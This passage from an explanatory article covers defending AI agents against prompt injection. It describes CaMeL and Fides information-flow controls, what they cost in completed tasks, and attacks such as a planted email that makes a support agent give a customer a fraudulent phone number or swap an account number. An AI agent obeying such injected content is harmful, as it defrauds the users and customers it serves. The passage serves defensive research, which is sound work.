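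Finally, a check that sits between the agent and its tools doesn't examine what the agent writes to the user, so it misses attacks that need no tool call. Some of the attacks that succeeded against AgentCap with GPT-4o only required the agent to write something to the user. For instance, a planted email could make the support agent tell a customer to ring a fraudulent telephone number.

### Following the data

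Information-flow systems address part of this by tracking where data came from and where it may go. The best known for agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts values from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records the source of every value and checks each tool call against a policy.

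Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to read the latest email about order 3108 and refund the delivery charge that the customer mentions. The first model writes a program that reads the email, extracts the amount and refunds order 3108. A note in the email can't add a refund for order 5521, because the program already exists when the second model reads the note. The note can change the amount, but the interpreter records that the amount came from an email, so the policy can limit it or require approval.

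Fides, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, instead labels data by whether its source is trustworthy and who may see it. The labels stay with the data as the agent works, and fixed rules check them against each tool call. If the agent reads a customer's address and then tries to post it publicly, the rules block the post because the address is labelled confidential, even though the agent is allowed to read addresses and to make public posts.

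CaMeL's clearest drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks with it. Aljumaily and colleagues cite its designers' result that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Ma and colleagues measured a much larger drop, from 63% to 90% of harmless tasks without CaMeL to 26% to 53% with it. They used different models and only three of the benchmark's four sets of tasks, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

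Containing hijacked agents is difficult partly because users ask them to act on details from outside content. One AgentDojo task is to pay a bill stored in a file, which includes the account number. A policy that rejects account numbers from untrusted files prevents the agent from paying the bill, but a policy that accepts them lets an attacker who can edit the file substitute another account. Ma and colleagues found that in 238 of the 389 attack cases they used, the user named the action but left a detail such as the amount or the recipient to outside content. The owner can resolve some of these cases with a list of approved suppliers, but a person will still need to check the first bill from a new supplier.
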